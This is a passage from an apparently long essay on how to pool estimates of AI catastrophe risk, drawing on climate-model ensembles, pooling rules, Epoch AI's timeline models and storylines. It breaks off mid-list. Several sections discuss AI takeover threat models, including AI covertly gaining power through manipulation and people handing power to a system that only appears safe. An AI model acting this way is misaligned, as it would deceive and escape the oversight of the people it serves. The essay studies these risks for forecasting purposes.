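But drawing each answer from a different person assumes that a person's answers to different steps are unrelated. Suppose an optimist gives every step 10% and a pessimist gives every step 95%. Their totals are 0.0001% and 74%, which average 37%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average falls to 2.1%, because most runs include several of the optimist's low numbers. When the economist kept each respondent's answers together, the average rose from 9.6% to about 17.3% and the geometric figure from 1.6% to about 2.3%.

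A second objection is that a chain in which every step must happen tends to give a low risk, especially when people are reluctant to assign any step a probability near 100%. It also leaves out other routes to the same catastrophe. One reader suspected that the same survey method would give far too *high* a risk with a model in which many things must go right for humanity to survive. If survival required six successes, each with a 60% chance, the risk would be 95%, compared with 4.7% if catastrophe required six steps with the same chance.

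The economist accepted that the essay covered only parameter uncertainty and that structural uncertainty needed separate treatment. He also tried a shorter, four-step chain, which gave fewer extremely low results and a similar geometric mean. This is some evidence that the exact number of steps wasn't responsible for the result. But because every version was still a chain, the finding that half of the runs fell below 3% shows only how the respondents' answers vary within one structure. It does not show that the real risk has a 50% chance of being below 3%.

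### The chance that a model is unsound

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to allow for a faulty structure in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were interested in arguments that some disaster is extremely unlikely, such as the argument that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the Earth. An estimate of this kind gives the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. The argument might instead rest on a false theory, an unsuitable model or a mistake in the calculation. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

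P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model gives a 1% risk of catastrophe. A reader is 80% confident that the model is sound, and would put the risk at 10% if it is unsound. The reader's overall estimate is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. More than two thirds of that comes from the possibility that the model is unsound, so refining the model's 1% would make little difference.

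The correction matters most for very small estimates. If an argument implies a risk of one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being faulty, and the risk in that case is one in a thousand, the total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the original figure. The correction can also lower high estimates. With the same 80% confidence and 10% fallback, a model's estimate of 50% would fall to 42%.

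The IPCC made the same kind of allowance when it turned a 90% range into a "likely" one, but the formula also requires an estimate of the risk if the model fails. That estimate is hard to justify. In the first example, lowering this fallback risk from 10% to 2% would reduce the total to 1.2%, and raising it to 30% would increase the total to 6.8%. Since the model itself can't supply the fallback risk, it has to come from other models or general knowledge, which might share the model's fault.

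The formula is still useful because it makes people state how much of their estimate depends on one structure. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the chain in *Dissolving AI Risk* has a sound structure, and would otherwise put the risk at 10%, should move from 1.6% to 5.8%.

### Reporting belief and plausibility separately

Lohn recommends reporting two numbers alongside the single probability. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence that it will not, and the difference between plausibility and belief represents ignorance.

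In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides might have stars too. A person who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the visible sides, but that number doesn't show that half the die is unknown.

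For AI risk, Lohn would ask experts to divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and the single probability is C / (C + N). This makes it possible for two people with very different probabilities to agree about part of the evidence. The sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration began with estimates of 0.1% and 25%, and Lohn shows that these are compatible with identical beliefs:

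| | C | N | I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50.05% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 0.05% | 99.85% |

If these were their real views, the groups would agree on the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they know. The figures are only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants these questions. Their stated reasons suggest they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

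The example also shows a weakness. When ignorance is nearly total, the probability depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers. If the concerned group's C rose from 0.05% to 0.15%, its probability would double to 50%, even though its plausibility would stay the same and its belief would still be close to zero.

Combining the beliefs of several experts is harder still. Suppose two experts put 15% and 20% belief in a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's answer is ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and the plausibility is 100% because neither has evidence against a catastrophe. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combinations in which the experts contradict each other have a total weight of 29%. Dempster's rule removes these contradictions and rescales what is left, which gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule counts them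 as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging, so that shared evidence doesn't count more than once. He acknowledges that no rule is always right, that some combinations produce paradoxical results, and that people have had less practice at estimating belief than probability. He aims to communicate uncertainty better and doesn't claim that the new numbers would be more accurate. Asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side would take little effort and would show whether a 5% estimate reflects good evidence of safety or very little evidence. But a policymaker who learns that a catastrophe has a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32% still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

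## Combining probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude

Climate models' results differ by a factor of two or three, so the kind of average climate scientists use makes little difference. The arithmetic mean of climate sensitivities of 2.60 °C and 5.64 °C is 4.12 °C, and the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 3.83 °C. Estimates of AI risk can differ a hundredfold, and then the *pooling rule*, the formula that combines several probabilities into one, can affect the result more than the weights do.

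### Two kinds of average

The *linear average* of n probabilities, with equal weights, is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The *geometric mean of odds* starts by converting each probability into odds, p / (1 − p), so that 25% becomes 1/3. If the odds are o₁ to oₙ, the pooled odds are

(o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

and dividing the pooled odds by one plus themselves turns them back into a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that this amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds, which explains the rule's other name, *logarithmic pooling*. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as long as the step from 1% to 9%.

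In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the median sceptic began at 0.1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. The linear average of the two is 12.6%. The geometric mean of their odds (0.0010 and 0.3333) is 0.018, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%, about a seventh of the linear average. A linear average would give 1.8% only if the concerned group's weight were cut from 50% to 7%.

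### When each rule is right

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule gives the correct probability. It then checks the results with simulations that control how the outcome and the two estimates come about.

The linear average is correct if exactly one of the estimates applies and nobody knows which. Their example is a question about "Cambridge" that doesn't specify which city it means. If the probability of a yes is 30% for the English city and 80% for the American one, and each reading is equally likely, the overall probability of a yes is 55%. Bayesian model averaging treats rival models the same way, assuming that one of them is right.

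The geometric mean of odds is correct if both forecasters are overconfident, with log-odds twice as extreme as their evidence justifies. It is also correct if both estimates rest on the same evidence. But two people who reason correctly from that evidence and the same starting point will arrive at the same number, and any average will return it. The shared-evidence case therefore doesn't help anyone choose a rule for combining 0.1% and 25%.

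Logarithmic pooling is also the method Lohn recommends for experts who have read the same articles, as many people who estimate AI risk have. The recommendation is based on the method's general properties, not on a proof that it gives the right answer in that situation.

If the forecasters have *independent* evidence, both averages are wrong. The correct odds are

o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π

where π is the probability that both started from. Suppose two experts start at 10% and each finds separate evidence that raises the estimate to 25%. The combined probability is 50%, which no average of 25% and 25% could produce. For 0.1% and 25%, the formula gives 3.2% if both forecasters started at 1%, and 0.3% if they started at 10%. Few people who estimate AI risk have separate evidence, so multiplying their odds would usually count the same arguments twice.

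Tammet and colleagues also measured how much a gambler would lose by using the wrong rule. The gambler splits a stake between the two outcomes according to the pooled probability, and the loss is how much more slowly their money grows than that of someone who knows the true probability. A loss of one bit halves the gambler's money relative to the other person's. When the linear average was correct, using the geometric mean of odds lost the gambler only 0.002 bits a round at the moderate probabilities tested. The same mistake with 0.1% and 25% would lose 0.21 bits, about a hundred times as much. Using the linear average when the geometric mean is correct would lose 0.11 bits. Tests on moderate probabilities can therefore make the choice of rule look much less important than it is for AI risk.

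*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that logarithmic pooling performs very well on real-world data, typically better than linear averaging, but none of that evidence concerns AI catastrophes.

### Splitting and updating a risk

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that the geometric mean of odds gives inconsistent answers when a risk comes in several forms. Suppose one modeller assigns 20% to extinction and 0.1% to permanent disempowerment, and another does the reverse, so both put the total risk at 20.1%. Averaging the probabilities of each form linearly preserves that total. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1.6% for each form, which reduces the total to 3.1%.

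One reply is to rescale the pooled probabilities so that all the outcomes, including no catastrophe, add up to 100%. In this example, rescaling raises the total probability of catastrophe only to 3.8%. The essay adds that the probability of one outcome would then depend on whether anybody had asked about the others.

The geometric mean of odds has the advantage of giving the same answer whether one pools the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both groups accept that some test result is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The geometric mean then gives 5.2% in either order, while the linear average gives 30% if one pools first and 25% if one updates first. To remove the difference, one also has to update the weights. The concerned group gave the test result a higher probability, so its weight should rise from 50% to 60%. This makes sense if the weights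 represent the chance that each model is right, but if someone fixes the weights for the sake of fairness, the linear average will still depend on the order.

### A lone high estimate

The two rules treat an outlier very differently. Each row of this table pools ten invented estimates with equal weights:

| Estimates | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of 0.1% and one of 25% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
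| Nine of 25% and one of 0.1% | 22.5% | 15.7% |
| Nine of 25% and one of one in a billion | 22.5% | 4.5% |

The linear average of ten estimates is always at least a tenth of the highest one, so a single modeller who puts the risk above 20% keeps the pooled risk above 2%, however low the other nine estimates are. With the geometric mean of odds, a single very low estimate can pull the pooled risk down almost without limit, and an estimate of exactly zero makes it zero.

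A reader's comment on *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a good example against the linear average. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The linear average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million. A reply kept the same numbers but changed the question to whether you will catch a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people estimate the chance from the length of the sequence. The tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, so the lone high estimate is the best one. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, telling the cases apart requires finding out why the tenth person disagrees.

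*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 11 published estimates of AI risk from well-known people, ranging from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). If we use the midpoint of any range and treat "under" and "over" figures as exact, the linear average is 41% and the geometric mean of odds is 36%. Without LeCun's estimate, the linear average rises only to 45%, but the geometric mean rises to 57%. None of these four numbers deserves much trust, because the list isn't a sample of expert opinion and the estimates refer to different kinds of "doom". Still, the comparison shows that the geometric result can depend heavily on whether one person says 0.01% or, for example, 1%.

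Another argument in the essay for the linear average is that the expected loss from a catastrophe is proportional to its probability, not to the logarithm of its odds. A precaution that would prevent the catastrophe and costs 5% of the damage is worth taking at a risk of 12.6% but not at 1.8%. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for any two estimates, both rules give results on the same side of 50%. The choice of rule therefore affects only decisions with a threshold other than 50%, and the threshold for precautions against a disaster is usually much lower.

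### Base rates from species, inventions and product defects

The choice of average made a sixfold difference in *Dissolving AI Risk*. It made a larger one in 2023, when Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for base rates for the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally more capable than people. He collected several reference classes, gave more weight to those he found more informative, and calculated both kinds of mean. These are some of his figures for the first fifty years:

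| What he estimated | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resources a newly superintelligent species takes over | 5.99% | 0.0141% |
| Share of other species that such a species drives extinct | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Chance of human extinction from known threats, such as asteroids | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
| Chance of human extinction from a threatening invention | 3.94% | 2.78% |
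| Share of products with a serious defect | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| Average over all his reference classes for extinction | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The two means in the first row differ by a factor of 425 because the estimates behind them range from 50% to less than one in ten billion. That row covers control of resources, which Freitas-Groff treats separately from extinction. Given these base rates, he expects AGI to take over a considerable share of the world's resources even if people survive.

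His headline result is a mean extinction risk by 2070 of "~0.03%-4%". Most of that range comes from the choice between the two formulas for the mean in the last row, not from disagreement about the facts.

In Freitas-Groff's data, half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived. He divided that share by eight, the number of great ape species, because the others have caused no known extinctions, and in another version by the roughly 450 species of primates. The three results are 50% if AGI resembles humans, 6.25% if it resembles a typical great ape and 0.11% if it resembles a typical primate. These are alternatives, so a linear average weighted by the probability of each seems more appropriate than a geometric mean.

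Some of the estimates were zero, which would have made the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced them with the next lowest value. He calls the exercise rough and doesn't treat the numbers as final.

### Epoch AI's five timeline models

The most careful attempt to weight rival AI models is Epoch AI's 2023 review of five models of when *transformative AI* will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An arrival date is only one input to an estimate of risk, but the review shows how the climate method works when there are no observations to check the models against. Eight staff members estimated how likely it was that each model's assumptions and method were essentially accurate, and Epoch AI averaged their answers.

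| Model | How it works | Arrival by 2050 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (Cotra) | Compares the computation needed with brains and evolution | 47% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors (Davidson) | Treats each year or amount of AI research as a failed trial | 11% | 0.28 |
| Insights | Extends the rate of major discoveries since 1945 | 8% | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | Predicts when a computer could simulate a human brain | 25% | 0.03 |
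| Phase transitions | Uses past jumps to much faster economic growth | 8% | 0.16 |

The first and fourth are *inside-view* models, which work from details such as the price of computation. The other three are *outside-view* models, which rely on broad historical rates. The pooled probability of arrival by 2050 depends on how one combines them:

| Method | Arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|
| Linear average, equal weights | 19.8% |
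| Linear average, staff weights (Epoch AI's published result) | 27% |
| Linear average, half the weight to each view | 22.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, equal weights | 16% |

Multiplying the rounded figures by the weights gives 28.9%, slightly more than the published 27%, probably because Epoch AI averaged smooth curves it had fitted to each model's results.

For this question, the weights mattered more than the pooling rule. The highest probability is only six times the lowest, so changing the rule lowers the equal-weight result by about four percentage points. The staff weights raise it by seven or more. Epoch AI warns that dates are more sensitive, and that its combined timelines depend even more on the pooling method than on the weights.

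Epoch AI chose the linear average because each model starts from different assumptions, the situation Tammet and colleagues describe. It used the geometric mean of odds for a separate set of five forecasts from people and groups who had weighed all the evidence they knew of. Those forecasts ranged only from 40% to 63% for 2050, and both methods give 57%.

### How the weights varied

Staff members disagreed widely in ways the average weights don't show, giving biological anchors anything from 0.14 to 0.83. The probability of arrival by 2050 is 16% with the weights of the person who trusted that model least and 41% with those of the person who trusted it most. Both worked at the same organisation and weighed the same five models. Their weights record how persuasive each of them found the models' assumptions, and no perfect-model test or past outcome limited how far apart the weights could be.

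Several entries also overlap. Cotra's biological anchors model had the largest weight of any model, and the five judgement-based forecasts included her personal forecast, which she derived from that model. Staff who trusted one tended to trust the other. A forecast by Holden Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the review. The forecasting team Samotsvety, whose members qualified partly by doing well on Metaculus, had a weight of 0.40, while Metaculus had 0.23. Freitas-Groff's base rates overlap with the timeline models, because he used Cotra's benchmarks to convert human years into the equivalent for a faster-thinking AI. Independence weights would have reduced some of this double counting, but Epoch AI did not apply any.

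Whole brain emulation raises a different problem, because it is a second *route* to transformative AI and not a rival account of the first. If machine learning has a 47% chance of getting there by 2050 and brain emulation independently has a 25% chance, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.47) × (1 − 0.25) = 60%

The linear average of the two probabilities, 47% and 25%, is 36%. That is lower than the chance of the first route alone, even though adding a way for something to happen should never make it less likely. Tammet and colleagues show that if the two routes are not independent, the overall probability can lie anywhere between the larger probability (47%) and the sum of both (72%).

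The same mistake is easy to make with AI risk. If one model gives a 5% chance that AI systems seize power and another gives a 2% chance that people use AI to cause an extinction-level pandemic, the chance that at least one of these happens is between 5% and 7%. Averaging the two gives 3.5%, which is too low. Anyone pooling AI risk models first has to check whether they estimate the same event or separate ones.

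### The five models against progress since

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that algorithmic efficiency and the size of training runs both grew faster than Cotra expected in her 2020 biological anchors model. Her median was about 2050, but analyses that put newer data into similar models give central estimates around 2030. The Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although Metaculus sets a lower bar than many definitions do.

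No choice of weights could have produced such an early date from the five models. Even with all the weight on biological anchors, the probability of arrival by 2050 would have been only 47%, and a geometric mean of odds could not have exceeded that either. If the current central estimates are right, all five models were too cautious, and the choice of weights affected only how much too cautious the combined estimate was.

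Newer models have a different structure. In Davidson's takeoff model, AI research speeds up once AI systems begin to do it, and full automation of that research could follow within a few years of the first noticeable help. Epoch AI has built one timeline model that doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain and another that connects AI progress to the wider economy. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of one path to automated AI research, and it belongs to a school of thought that expects AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

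If transformative AI arrived by 2030, that would only weakly favor one of the two leading models over the other. Biological anchors gave it an 8% chance and semi-informative priors gave it 6%, so by Bayes' theorem the weight on biological anchors would rise only from 50% to 57%. Because both models gave the event similarly low probabilities, a reader would do better to ask which assumptions had failed than to recalculate the weights.

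### Different questions

Pooling probabilities makes sense only if they describe the same event. Epoch AI cautions that its sources did not all define transformative AI or AGI the same way. For example, Samotsvety forecast a system that could pass a demanding conversation test, while the brain emulation model forecast a simulated brain.

Forecasts about AI can differ by decades depending on how they define the outcome. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of human labour it was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it affects society. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

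Estimates of catastrophe vary at least as much in what they measure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, and counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Those two thresholds alone are far apart, since a large financial crash could pass the second without killing anybody.

| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
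|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's original report | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5% |
| Survey of AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5% |
| Freitas-Groff | Human extinction | By 2070 | 0.03% to 4% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

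The first two estimates match partly by coincidence, because the survey includes routes to catastrophe that Carlsmith left out and has no deadline. If Carlsmith's 5.1% were spread evenly from 2021 to 2070 and the same yearly risk continued, the total risk would reach about 8% by 2100. But the yearly risk is unlikely to be constant, so even changing the end date requires a model of how the risk varies over time.

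Estimates can also be confusing to compare because they assume different conditions. The experts in the 2026 study put the probability of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if AI development continues as usual. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, only five kinds of harm stayed above 10%. Averaging a business-as-usual estimate with one that allows for new safeguards is like averaging warming projections for high and low emissions.

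Even nearly identical questions can produce answers that aren't comparable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a public event at Harvard University an adapted version of the researchers' survey question. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the question had an added condition about AI development continuing unimpeded, respondents picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and more than two years had passed since the researchers' survey. We can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap, although who was in the audience probably mattered.

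### What a common protocol would have to fix

CMIP avoids most of these problems by using the same inputs and output variables for every climate model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for influential AI forecasting models to face scrutiny comparable to that in climate modelling, with published sensitivity tests and regular comparison with events. This scrutiny would be much easier if the models were first applied to the same questions.

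A protocol for AI risk models would have to define the outcomes, probably several. Extinction, permanent disempowerment and a disaster that kills a million people each need a separate probability, and the protocol would need a rule for cases that fit two definitions. Each model would provide a probability for every year up to a fixed date such as 2100, so nobody has to guess how to convert a probability "by 2070" into one "by 2100".

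The protocol would also have to specify the conditions that every modeller assumes, as CMIP does with emissions scenarios. Suppose modeller A gives an 80% chance that very capable AI arrives by 2070 and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. Modeller B gives 20% and 40%. Both report a total risk of 8%, so they appear to agree. If both must assume that such AI arrives in 2040, A's answer might still be about 10% and B's about 40%. The same approach could separate disagreement about politics from disagreement about technology, with one scenario in which governments keep the present rules and another in which they require strict safety tests.

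CMIP's simplest experiments may be the most useful ones to copy. One of them quadruples carbon dioxide overnight, which no one expects to happen, to show how strongly each model responds. In an AI equivalent, every modeller could halve the chance that developers miss a dangerous goal during testing, and then compare how far the risk falls. If a model's estimate hardly changes, most of its risk must come from something else. Modellers of cyberattacks could also do a historical run, using only data up to some year to predict the attacks that followed. Modellers of extinction could do this only for the early steps in their models.

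Modellers would need to publish each step's probability and each input's source, so that readers could see which models share an estimate or a premise. They would also need to state whether a model covers one route to catastrophe or all of them, since that determines whether to average its result with the others or combine it as a separate danger.

Agreeing on all this would be harder for AI risk models than it was for climate models, which already calculate temperature in every grid cell. An AI risk model built around one chain of events may have no term for a government's response, and its author would have to invent one to take part. Some results would then reflect hurried additions more than the original argument. Requiring answers to only a few questions and making the rest optional would limit this problem.

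## Informal models and decisions without agreed weights

Many influential accounts of AI catastrophe could not fit into a common protocol because they are written arguments or scenarios with no probability attached. Nobody can average them with Carlsmith's 5%, but ignoring them would discard much of what people have worked out about how a catastrophe might happen. Climate scientists use a similar kind of account, the *storyline*, alongside their ensembles.

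### Storylines in climate science

*Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) defines a storyline as a physically consistent chain of past or possible future events. Scientists try to understand what drives the events and whether each driver is plausible, without estimating the storyline's probability beforehand.

One of their examples is a flood in the Swiss Alps. On 8 October 2011 a cold front reached Switzerland, and over the next two days northerly winds brought heavy snow. On 10 October a warm front arrived with a narrow band of very moist air. Rain and melting snow caused floods and mudflows, which blocked roads and a tunnel. Forecasters had not predicted the event because their models didn't reproduce a small local circulation that concentrated the rain on one side of a valley.

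Scientists can study how the same chain of events would unfold in a warmer climate. Warmer air holds more moisture, so the same winds would carry more water to the mountains. Such events should become rarer in autumn and more common in winter, when frozen ground absorbs less water but colder snow needs more heat to melt. Planners can learn what would make the next flood worse, even if nobody knows how likely that flood is.

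Storylines can also reveal differences that an average hides. Zappa's *Storylines of regional climate change* describes projections of winter rainfall around the Mediterranean from 36 climate models. Most models project less rain, but some project more drying at 2 °C of global warming than others do at 4 °C. These differences partly reflect how strongly the upper air over the tropics warms and how the high-altitude winds circling the Arctic respond in each model.

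Combining a strong or weak response of each gives four storylines. In the worst one, the whole region dries especially fast, while in two others the drying is concentrated in the east or the west. Averaging the models can hide such patterns. If half the models project 20% less rain in the east and no change in the west, and the other half project the reverse, the average is 10% less rain everywhere, which no model projects. Zappa regards all four storylines as equally plausible until evidence rules one out, and advises local planners to keep the worst case in mind.

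### Whether vivid stories mislead

Shepherd and colleagues recommend storylines partly because of *availability bias*. People who haven't experienced a disaster recently tend to act as though one is less likely than it is, while people who have tend to act as though one is more likely. In 1995 an official report warned that a storm could flood a subway station at the southern tip of Manhattan. A new station costing about $550 million opened beside it in 2009 without substantial flood protection, and Hurricane Sandy flooded the new station three years later.

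Studies that simulated particular storms had more effect on emergency planning. Before Sandy arrived, the transit authority removed signal equipment from the tunnels most likely to flood. Most of the subway was running again within a week, rather than the month it might otherwise have taken.

But availability bias is also a reason to object to storylines, because a vivid account that can make people take a neglected risk seriously can also make them overestimate a very small one. Detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true exactly as written. A story with eight steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, has only a 17% chance of happening in full.

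Climate scientists have had a related dispute about extreme weather. *Overstating the effects of anthropogenic climate change* (García-Portela and Maraun, 2023) examines the criticism that storylines could exaggerate the role of climate change in these events. A storyline study typically takes the weather pattern as given and calculates how much worse warming made the outcome. Suppose warming increases the damage from a certain kind of storm by 20% but makes such storms half as frequent. The average yearly damage would fall by 40%, even though each storm is worse. *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning* (2026) treats storylines and probability estimates as complementary. That seems right, because a storyline explains the severity of an event and a probability estimate shows how often to expect it.

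Written accounts of AI catastrophe may also lead readers to overestimate its probability, because many of them are warnings. They describe what could happen if nobody acts, so a reader who takes one as a forecast will leave out people's efforts to prevent the catastrophe. But nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so availability bias could also lead people to dismiss the possibility. We can't tell which error is larger without a separate estimate of the probability.

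### Turning a written argument into numbers

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that scenarios without estimates of likelihood and harm cannot support real trade-offs. For example, a government that can fund only one safety programme needs some idea of which danger is greater.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to supply such estimates. It started with a conceptual model of the main arguments about AI risk and later turned Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive model. The project used Analytica, a program that diagrams uncertain quantities and calculates how they affect one another. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to assess Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median estimate of the total risk was about 9%. A few entries are blank because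 some reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem.

The project also includes less detailed arguments. One is that advanced AI would resemble a second intelligent species, which might displace humans as humans displaced other animals. Another is that past predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, even when detailed arguments supported them. Users rate how strongly these arguments point to catastrophe, from 0 to 1, and choose how much weight to give them relative to the six premises.

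Suppose someone estimates a 1% risk from the less detailed arguments and takes a linear average of that and Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of 5.1%. If Carlsmith's estimate gets three times as much weight, the result is 4.1%. If both get equal weight, as participants at a workshop on the model recommended, it is about 3%. No data determine which weighting is right.

Turning a story into numbers can lose important features of it. The workshop participants discussed several kinds of AI takeover, including one in which AI gains power covertly through manipulation and economic pressure, and another in which people willingly hand power to a system that only appears safe. Carlsmith's fourth premise, that power-seeking AI does over $1 trillion of damage, fits some of these scenarios poorly, because a quiet takeover might do little visible damage until it was complete.

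His third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build, also covers very different situations. In one, careful developers have safe AI that can help defend against dangerous systems, and in another nobody has safe AI. Anyone who estimates the later premises has to average over both. Several participants suggested splitting the third premise into the chance that someone builds a dangerous system and the difficulty of building a safe one.

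The choice of structure can also create effects that were not in the original argument. As in *Dissolving AI Risk*, uncertainty about the inputs lowered the median. When the project replaced each of Carlsmith's probabilities with a range and widened the ranges, the median total probability fell from 5% to about 0.75%. The mean barely changed, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. The mean is the relevant figure for the probability of a single catastrophe.

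A less demanding option is to use categories. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on common scales of likelihood and impact. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide which category a scenario belongs in, and two risks in the same category can differ considerably.

### Finding steps that numerical models leave out

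Written accounts can also improve numerical models without becoming models themselves. Jackson and colleagues warn that a risk model usually covers only some of the possible scenarios, so its total may be a lower bound on the risk. A modeller can search written scenarios for routes to catastrophe that the model lacks.

The quiet takeover is one such route. Carlsmith's calculation gives a 7.3% chance that the first three premises are true but no trillion-dollar disaster follows. Suppose that in that case AI systems have a 20% chance of permanently taking control without a disaster beforehand. If 95% of such takeovers count as existential catastrophes, as in Carlsmith's final premise, this route adds 1.4 percentage points and raises the total from 5.1% to 6.5%. The 20% is invented, but the calculation shows how a scenario with no probability attached can reveal a gap in a quantitative model.

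Dutch planners have used storylines in much the same way. The Delta Commission divided sea level rise into its components and built a plausible account of how each might develop under extreme warming. When a later study used a similar method and projected higher seas, the government's Delta Programme commissioned new research on what this would mean for the country's safety.

This use of stories keeps only what fits the existing model, so reducing a whole scenario to one extra branch may lose the timing of events and how they reinforce each other. The search can also be biased, because authors who write warnings will describe more ways for things to go wrong than ways for people to recover. A modeller who adds every new danger should also look for plausible ways to avoid catastrophe, such as an early failure that leads governments to impose strict controls before AI systems become more capable.

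### Testing plans against separate scenarios

A third possibility is to leave the stories unweighted and ask how a plan would perform in each. Shepherd and colleagues describe a study of water supplies from the upper Colorado River in which researchers ran a model of the water system under three simulations of the regional climate, with and without a proposed adaptation. Water managers helped develop the storylines and chose the measures of success. The "hotter and drier" storyline also included beetle infestations and wildfires that could destroy forests and change how water reached the river.

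An AI developer could test an emergency shutdown plan against several written accounts of catastrophe. The plan might work if an AI system suddenly attacked computer networks and staff noticed within minutes. It would probably fail if people gave AI systems more power gradually, over many years, because they might never recognise any moment as an emergency. This would be a good reason to add regular reviews of how much authority the systems have, whichever scenario is more likely.

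However, planners can't tell from these tests how much to spend on each weakness. If protecting against one scenario costs ten times as much as protecting against another, they again have to consider how likely each one is. Choosing the scenarios is also a hidden form of weighting, because any scenario the planners leave out gets a weight of zero, and a plan that passes every test may still fail in one of those.

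### Setting a price with rival hurricane models

Even when every model gives a number, people may have no reliable way to weight the models. Reporting belief and plausibility separately shows how much is unknown, but doesn't determine what to do. For such decisions, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg's *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* adapts the *confidence approach* of the decision theorist Brian Hill, in which more important decisions require a wider range of probabilities.

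Their case is an insurer that covers hurricane damage in the United States. Insurers buy hurricane models from specialist firms. One firm combines 13 models, some of which contradict each other. One group assumes that the quiet 1970s and 1980s were part of a natural cycle that could return, while another attributes them to aerosols that cooled the sea. Usable hurricane records cover at most 120 years, but British regulators require insurers to limit their risk of ruin to once in 200 years. Some insurers distrust the weighted average and multiply it by a safety factor, which managers choose without a clear method.

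To show how the confidence approach works, Roussos and colleagues imagine an insurer with a single contract, which pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2021. The insurer must hold $100,000 in reserve, at a yearly cost of 5%. If p is the probability of a hurricane, the minimum price is

$5,000 + p × $100,000

Ten invented models, listed from the best to the worst score on past data, put p at 0.70%, 0.71%, 0.68%, 0.74%, 0.76%, 0.61%, 0.83%, 0.86%, 0.91% and 0.92%. Weighting them by their scores gives 0.72%, and a price of $5,720. The confidence approach takes five steps instead:

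1. **Build nested sets.** Start with the best model and add the others in order. The range grows from 0.70% alone to 0.70–0.71%, then 0.68–0.71%, and eventually 0.61–0.92%. Because each range contains the previous one, the insurer can be at least as confident in the wider range.
2. **Group the sets by confidence.** Sets of one to four models provide low confidence, five to eight medium, and nine or ten high. The insurer uses the narrowest range in each group.
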